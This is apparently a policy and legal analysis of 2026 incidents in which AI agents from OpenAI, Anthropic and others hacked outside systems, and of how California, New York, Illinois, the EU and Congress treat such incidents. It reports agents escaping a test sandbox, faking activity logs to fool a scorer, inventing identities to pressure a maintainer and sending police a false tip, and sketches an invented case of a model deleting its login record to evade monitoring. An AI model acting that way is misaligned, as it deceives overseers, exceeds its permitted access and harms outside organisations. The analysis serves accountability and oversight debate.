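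A pure fault frame would leave out the model's behavior. The institute did leave internet access on, and switching it off would have prevented the incident. But an engineer who learned only that would have no reason to examine the model, which might behave the same way in a customer's system that needs internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Anthropic took much the same view in September, when it wrote that isolation would have stopped its incidents but that Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

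Seth's first point still holds, because a report can describe the deception without the word "rogue". The sentence "The model invented people to vouch for its code, and AISI had no monitoring that could stop it" describes what the model did and what the institute failed to do. The word "rogue" describes neither, and it suggests a rebellion that no one has found. Anthropic reported that the models in its four incidents had pursued no goals beyond the assigned task.

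Anthropic's term "dishonesty" is as humanlike as "rogue", and a strict reader of Seth would presumably reject it too. But it is more useful, because a test can count how often a model tells people things it has good reason to think are false.

### Did one disclosure lead to others?

Anthropic gave OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for its review, so the link between the two is firm. The review took a day to find incidents that had been in the records for up to three months, which suggests that they had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked for them.

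OpenAI also made disclosure less damaging for the companies that followed. Suppose that disclosing first does a company 40 units of harm and disclosing second does 15, because the news is less surprising and the company can compare itself favourably with its rival. If silence carries a 20% chance of an exposure that would do 100 units of harm, its expected harm is 20, so the company would stay silent if it had to go first and publish if it could go second. This report used the same invented figures earlier to illustrate the difference between the rogue-AI frame and the fault frame, and a rival's disclosure may matter as much as the frame.

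Anthropic's decision to let outsiders check its July account also led to another disclosure before they had begun. While gathering material for METR, staff discovered that the first search had missed some transcripts, which led them to the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

AISI found the problem through its own security alert and would have had to tell the people affected regardless of what OpenAI did, so its incident doesn't belong in this chain. The earlier announcements may have made it easier for AISI to publish a week later, but AISI said it published so that others could learn from its experience.

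It is unclear whether Meta disclosed its case voluntarily. Scientific American reported that Meta had also "disclosed" an incident, in which a mistake in a test put one of its models online and the model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. But AISI's September list of similar incidents cites a Reuters story of 5 August that credited the news to The Information, a technology publication. If journalists had the story first, Meta was confirming a leak, which is a much weaker example of voluntary disclosure than Anthropic's. Either way, Meta doesn't appear to have published anything as detailed as the accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic had urged other labs to conduct similar reviews, but a developer that announced nothing that summer may have found nothing or may not have looked.

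Anthropic has continued to disclose incidents, though not always quickly enough for the people affected. On 9 October it revealed that, during a test, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

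## What reporting laws count as an incident

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law on reporting AI incidents had been in force for more than six months. A state official later said the law did not cover the breach. Under the law, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it fit one of four categories. Three of them require somebody to get hurt or a disaster to happen, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer.

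### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
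2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

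These thresholds are very high, given that the duty is only to fill in a short form. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the first category would not apply. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to events that "actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

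New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's new law define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, but give companies much less time to report one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the New York law with California's, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) covers the Illinois law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
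| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; yearly audits from 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that one occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
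| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A Californian developer can argue that it hasn't discovered an incident while it is still working out whether the event qualifies. A "reasonable belief" standard leaves less room for that argument because it depends on the facts the company had rather than the conclusion it reached.

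The penalties are small relative to company revenue. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies them only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but that section sets no penalty if they don't.

The company also writes the account of the incident. A California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires much the same information. New York's law leaves the company freer to frame an event. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, nothing in the act stops a large developer from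 asserting that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

All three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws and will publish only anonymised totals each year. California's first totals are due in January 2027.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the breach fit that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that it might meet one or more of the category's elements but was much less likely to meet them all.

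They found the evidence of deception ambiguous. The agents had tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which looks deceptive, but they might just have been using every means they had. Nothing published in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

The August investigations filled much of that gap. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents wanted to conceal how they got their answers, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. That is hard to describe as anything but deception. But the statute requires deception against the developer, used to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer grades work without controlling or monitoring anything. The agents had left the test environment through a software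 flaw, which subverts a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. OpenAI could therefore concede that its models deceived it and subverted its controls, but deny that they used the deception to subvert the controls.

California's AI law excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. News reports described a broader exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. But OpenAI's test measured how well models exploit software flaws, and Arnold and Llerena also thought the exclusion probably did not apply.

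The rest of the statute supports that reading. The exclusion appears only in the fourth category, so a test that injured somebody could still be reportable under the others. The form's question about internal use would also make little sense if the duty covered only models that customers can buy. The narrow exclusion makes sense because when a developer tests whether its model will deceive it, deception is a result the test was designed to detect.

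Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements, and a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage is far less severe than a mass-casualty event. However, the element concerns risk, not actual harm. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, including unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. The breach involved both of these, but not on the scale the definition requires. A regulator arguing that the element was met could quote OpenAI's August account, which used the phrases "warning shot" and "real loss of control". The July account, which described the models as "hyperfocused", would offer little support.

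The description a company chooses can therefore decide whether it thinks it has to report.

| Description of the breach | Result under the deception category |
|---|---|
| A fault: weak isolation and missing monitors let the models out | No deception, so no report |
| A deception: agents falsified records to hide what they had done | Reportable if this subverted OpenAI's controls and showed increased catastrophic risk |
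| A test result: a hacking test produced more hacking than expected | Not excluded, because the test was not designed to elicit deception, but a company that misreads the exclusion will stop here |

California officials read the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but it leaves unclear which required element the breach lacked.

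Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The state was probably right on the evidence available in July. The August evidence makes that less certain, although the gap between the deception and the escape would still give OpenAI a respectable defence. No court has ruled on the question. Only the state's attorney general, who has announced an investigation into the breach, can sue for the penalty.

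The other 2026 cases also showed that the fourth category does not cover a model that deceives only people other than its developer. In AISI's test, for example, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer it had no connection to.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

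OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

This definition avoids most of the trouble with the deception category, because nobody has to decide what the model intended or whether a catastrophe had become more likely. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and the database that Opus 4.7 reached in Anthropic's tests. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. But the definition is tailored closely to the incident OpenAI had just had, and it would apparently not cover a model that damaged another company's equipment without touching its confidential information.

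Critics suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he thought the rules might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued for fewer state requirements partly because early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is weaker for SB 53 because the law applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few small start-ups can afford.

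OpenAI had left the legislature ten days to act before its session ended on 31 August, and the amendment apparently did not pass. California did enact a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But at a 27 October oversight hearing on SB 53, lawmakers were still promising a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

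### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for risky uses of AI and for the most capable models. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply. The Act is phasing in its rules for these systems. Providers must tell national authorities about any serious incident. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

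A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later study of the causes.

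Describing an incident as a fault helps a company less here than in California, because the law explicitly covers malfunctions and a single death or serious injury is enough to count as an incident. The company still has some influence over when it reports, since it is usually the first to judge whether its system caused the harm, but the final deadline applies whatever it decides.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed, adds deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue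 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

The Hugging Face breach fits the code's cybersecurity category much better than anything in SB 53. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawmakers presumably meant planned trials, not a test that reached the real world by accident. OpenAI could cite the exemption for its unreleased prototype, but less easily for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. "It was only a test" is therefore a serious legal argument in Europe, but mostly a misreading of the law in California.

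Both European duties also largely depend on harm, so a company can usually keep a near miss to itself.

### Triggers that don't depend on the explanation

Arnold and Llerena object that under the state laws' deception category, a company cannot tell whether it should report an incident until it has the information needed to judge it. Reporting is supposed to produce that information. They would still have companies report deception and loss of control, but also events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that revealed a failure of safety or security.

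These grounds are broader, but a company can still dispute some of them, for instance by claiming that it expected an event. The federal crash rule that covered Cruise leaves less room for dispute, because it requires a report when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, whoever was at fault.

An AI law could have similar triggers, requiring a developer to report whenever its model entered another organisation's computer system without permission, or whenever staff stopped a model to prevent harm to outsiders. The first trigger would have covered the breaches involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whether the companies blamed misalignment or an open connection. It need not produce many reports, since Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found only three such incidents.

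A factual trigger fails if nobody notices the fact. OpenAI, for example, had not run its monitors on the July tests. A company that must report every alert also has a reason to set up fewer monitors. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if an assessment creates the duty to report. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory is therefore an important complement to any such trigger.

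They also suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency. This would have suited Anthropic, which had to withdraw part of its first explanation. If the notice had no box for the cause, a company would have less reason to guess the cause.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a more general way to compare such schemes. It studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that their designers face: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have happened, how the duty is enforced, whether reporters are anonymous, and what follows a report. SB 53's critics have concentrated on which types of incident count and whether harm must have happened. Who receives the reports can matter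 as much, and aviation is the best-known example.

### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

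The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. If the FAA finds out about a violation by other means, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

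This arrangement changes the calculation for a company that would otherwise stay silent. Suppose that a developer thinks a near miss has a 10% chance of becoming public, and that exposure after silence would cost it 100. Silence costs it 10 on average, while a public announcement costs 60 under the negligence frame. A confidential report costs 5 in staff time and reduces the loss from any later exposure to 40, because the regulator waives its penalty. The company then expects to lose 9 and files the report. (These are invented figures, and the narrow margin is deliberate. If the waiver reduced the loss only to 60, the company would expect to lose 11 and would stay silent.)

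The case for sharing near misses is strong in AI, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. But aviation's scheme would need a lot of adaptation. It protects individual pilots and controllers, who are so numerous that removing a name usually hides the person. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about 700 cooperating agents would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. California's anonymised totals may have a similar problem.

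Requiring violations to be inadvertent would also cause problems. The breach at Hugging Face was inadvertent, but running the test without monitors was a choice. A waiver that covered such choices would excuse the carelessness that a regulator most needs to discourage, but excluding them might lead companies to stop reporting incidents that involved them.

State laws give individual employees some protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who reports a worrying but less serious near miss might not be protected.

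### Mixed systems and the objections to them

Aviation also has compulsory reports. Aircraft operators must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and of certain listed events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. CSET's proposal for hybrid reporting would similarly require reports of the worst AI events, keep reports of the rest voluntary, and give the public a channel for reporting.

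The state laws already contain a basic version of this. California requires reports about frontier models, encourages them for less powerful ones, and lets members of the public submit their own. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the breach itself. But voluntary reporters get little in return. SB 53's reporting rules do not waive penalties and, unlike CIRCIA, do not stop plaintiffs from using a report as evidence.

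Adam Thierer has warned that a federal incident database could invite lawsuits. He has also argued for a "learning period" in which states could not add new AI rules, partly because companies would otherwise face different rules in different states.

The warning about lawsuits applies most strongly to a public database that names companies. Lawmakers could address much of this concern by keeping reports confidential and barring their use in court, while leaving plaintiffs free to prove the same facts with other evidence. Caroline Jeanmaire replies that a company that learns from other companies' incidents has better evidence of reasonable care. Her argument also applies to confidential reports if the agency shares the lessons.

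The patchwork of state laws is small so far. A company would have to report an incident covered by all three laws to four state bodies under two deadlines, but the laws share one definition of an incident and the form is short. All three also let companies comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state recognises as at least substantially equivalent. Congress could remove most of the duplication by passing such a rule.

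A more serious objection is that agencies may collect reports and do nothing with them. Arnold and Llerena warn that information has little value if it stays in a state office with limited authority, and they want agencies to have the power to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, likewise urges California to decide how to triage incident information and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

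### One near miss under seven rules

In another invented case, a large frontier developer uses an unreleased model to rewrite billing software for a water company. The model finds a password for the pump controls, which it does not need, and logs in. It then deletes the record of this login from the developer's activity log so that the monitoring software will not interrupt the job. An engineer notices 40 minutes later and cuts off the model's access. The pumps run normally throughout.

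| Rule | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| California | Perhaps, within 15 days. The model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, outside any test, but the developer can deny that this showed increased catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Perhaps, on the same grounds, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| EU, Article 73 | No. Nobody suffered serious harm, and billing software is not normally high-risk |
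| EU, Article 55 | Probably not, for lack of harm, though the code's cybersecurity category leaves some doubt |
| OpenAI's proposed definition | Doubtful. Pump controls are not confidential information, and the model was at work, not in training or evaluation |
| A trigger for entering outside systems without permission | Yes |
| A confidential scheme like aviation's | No, but the engineer could report it with some protection |

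The developer might describe the deletion in its own records as a "log clean-up error". If an official accepted that description, the deletion would not count as deception, and the three state laws would not require a report. The developer would still have to report under the trigger for entering outside systems, because the model had logged in to the pump controls.

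## How legislators and regulators responded in 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the US House introduced a bill to let the government shut such models down. By early December, state attorneys general and senators of both parties had sent demands to OpenAI, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations. Many of the American politicians called the models "rogue", but nearly all of them made demands of the companies.

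### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, gives their two reasons. The first was that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "recently went rogue". The second was that the Commerce Department had shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities using an export law, which the sponsors thought was an awkward tool for that purpose.

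The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

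The word "rogue" appears in the press release and not in the bill, but the bill comes close to writing the rogue-AI frame into law. Covered incidents include those in which a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides a "capability, intention, or action" from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company that blamed a bug might still have to report the incident, although its lawyers could dispute whether faulty software has a goal.

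The bill probably would not have applied to the breach that its sponsors cited. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill also applies only if a company had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, so on a literal reading it might not cover a new model until the January after its release.

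In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Letters to OpenAI

In the harshest of the early letters, written on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and called this "misconduct" (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They framed the incident almost entirely as negligence and did not call the models "rogue". They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to stop testing its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it did so responsibly. Stopping those tests would make it harder for the company to find out what a model can do before customers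 get it.

On the same day, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing. The title of their announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), was much closer to OpenAI's own description of the event.

A week later, 29 House Democrats combined the frames in a letter released by Congressman Casar's office (2026). They raised the prospect of a "rogue AI model" acting "in defiance of human commands", but also asked about OpenAI's "potential negligence" and "culpability". One of their 23 questions was how often an agent had exceeded its permitted limits in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anybody. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Greg Casar, who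 had led the first letter, called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs, according to a second letter from Congressman Casar's office.

### The September inquiries

OpenAI's long account of 26 August raised further questions. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman that he was opening an investigation. He called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once it knew what its agents were doing, and complained that it had redacted important details (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over documents and answer 16 questions, including "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

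Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same date. In his letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he used "rogue" repeatedly but criticized OpenAI for putting performance and profit ahead of safety. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked why the company had not disclosed this and called for mandatory independent audits. A day later, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to the investigation the company had already published.

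Companies do not have to answer a senator's letter, and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that they often respond with documents that answer nothing. The most visible result of Hawley's investigation so far is a hearing his subcommittee held on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due.

### Criminal liability for developers

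Hawley titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" and used it to argue for strict liability for developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). At the same hearing, Chris Painter of METR asked for more public disclosure of incidents, and Paul Ohm warned that the main US hacking statute fits AI agents poorly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

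Hawley and Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat who had reacted so strongly to Anthropic's espionage report, wrote a bill to close the gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute in three ways, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

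- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers.

Hawley argued that companies would take more care over safety if they had to answer for the damage. Murphy argued that hacking is a crime and executives could go to prison for it.

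"Reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are terms from negligence law. Frontier developers publish their models' scores on hacking tests, so they could hardly deny knowing that the models can hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and OpenAI's decision to run its July tests without monitors would be hard to defend.

Criminal liability on that standard would be severe, since American criminal law usually requires at least recklessness for a serious offence. It could also discourage disclosure, because an executive who might go to prison over an unmonitored test has a strong reason to keep it secret unless another law requires a report.

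No committee appears to have voted on the bill since. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### Who has to act

| Date | Response | Description of the event | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | A model that "went rogue" | Developers keep a way to shut systems down; the government can order its use |
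| 3 August | 15 attorneys general | "Misconduct" by OpenAI | Preserve evidence; stop hacking tests |
| By 3 August | House subcommittee leaders | A "serious AI security incident" | A briefing |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | A "rogue AI model" and possible negligence | Release the logs; answer 23 questions |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Rogue agents | Federal standards for organisations that deploy agents |
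| 9 September | Hawley's investigation | Models "going rogue" at a "reckless" company | Documents; answers to 16 questions |
| 9 September | Blumenthal's letter | A "rogue operation" and a failure of safeguards | Answers; compulsory audits |
| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act | "Rogue AI", in the title of the hearing | Criminal and civil liability |

Ahmed and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC both argued that humanlike language about AI helps companies avoid responsibility, but in Congress it mostly didn't. Six of these eight responses came with the word "rogue", and five of the six put the main burden on developers. The exception is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which focuses on organisations that deploy agents rather than on developers such as the company whose models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would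 have a federal agency publish standards and best practices for those organisations.

These politicians seem to have reasoned like the participants in Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments, who could blame an AI system heavily and still blame its negligent developer. When a machine escapes its owner's control, people have reason to ask why the owner couldn't control it.

But the table has a selection effect, because a legislator persuaded by the word "rogue" that nobody was to blame would not have written to OpenAI and so would not appear in it. The word may also affect jurors differently. When jurors had to divide the fault again, some moved an AI system's share to the victim or user.

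### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). The questions about containment and testing fit the negligence frame because they concern how much care a company takes, and the Commission can ask them without deciding whether a model can go rogue.

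It is less certain that the AI Act applies. The Next Web wrote in September that the breach fell under the Act's duty to report serious incidents, but by October it had also reported that some lawyers believed the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

The exemption is a weaker defence for models that were already on sale. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, and it would be odd if it did not cover a break-in that happened during such a test. The companies also have an argument about timing, because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. The underlying duties, however, had begun a year earlier.

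### Whether disclosure attracts enforcement

Both companies facing investigation in Europe had published accounts of what their models did. In OpenAI's case, this is weak evidence that disclosure led to the investigation, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. But no one outside OpenAI knew about the warnings its staff missed in May and June until the company described them, and Hawley then based his charge of recklessness on them. Three of the 11 document requests in the attorneys general's letter also quote the July post, and six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed that letter.

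Anthropic's case is more troubling because no victim was looking for the culprit when the company disclosed its incident. The Commission's reported plans don't mention Meta, which published much less about a test in which one of its models also hacked another company. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as Meta's incident being less serious.

A developer that has so far stayed silent could draw an unwelcome lesson. In the earlier example, a company that disclosed after a rival expected to lose 15, and one that stayed silent expected to lose 20, from a 20% chance of an exposure costing 100. If disclosure now also brings an investigation that costs 10, it costs 25 and the company keeps quiet. (The figures are still invented.)

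Regulators could reverse this by putting the same questions to companies that have disclosed nothing. If that raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected loss from silence would be 30, and disclosure would again be less damaging. Casar's question about undisclosed events does this for only one company, which had already made a disclosure. Regulators could also treat companies that come forward more leniently. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would do this to a modest extent by requiring the department to consider whether a company had voluntarily disclosed its violation when setting a penalty.

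Incomplete disclosure has not protected OpenAI from criticism. Hawley objected to the redactions, Casar to the missing logs and Blumenthal to the German website. The letters therefore give companies a reason to publish everything or nothing, and a company whose near miss is still secret may well find it easier to publish nothing.

### What else moved politics

The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)", three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models. The breach was a reason for the press release, and perhaps for introducing the bill that week, but it can't have been the source of the idea. The bill fits the breach badly because it was drafted before the breach was disclosed.

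Hawley had suggested his remedy even earlier, when he asked Altman at a 2023 hearing, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*). In September 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed treating AI systems as products that people could sue over (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The audits that Blumenthal wanted come from a bill he and Hawley introduced the same month (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

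Politicians in Washington were also arguing about frontier models before July. A June executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, criticised the review as poorly explained. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI was developing faster than people's ability to control it, according to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. Senate Democrats called the breach a "dramatic example" in an August letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), but they mainly criticised the administration's "ad hoc" approach.

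On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In his letter, dated 9 September, Hawley cites these warnings as well as OpenAI's report. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* presented the investigation largely as a response to the warnings, while Axios reported that Hawley had tied its launch to OpenAI's findings. The letter is consistent with both accounts.

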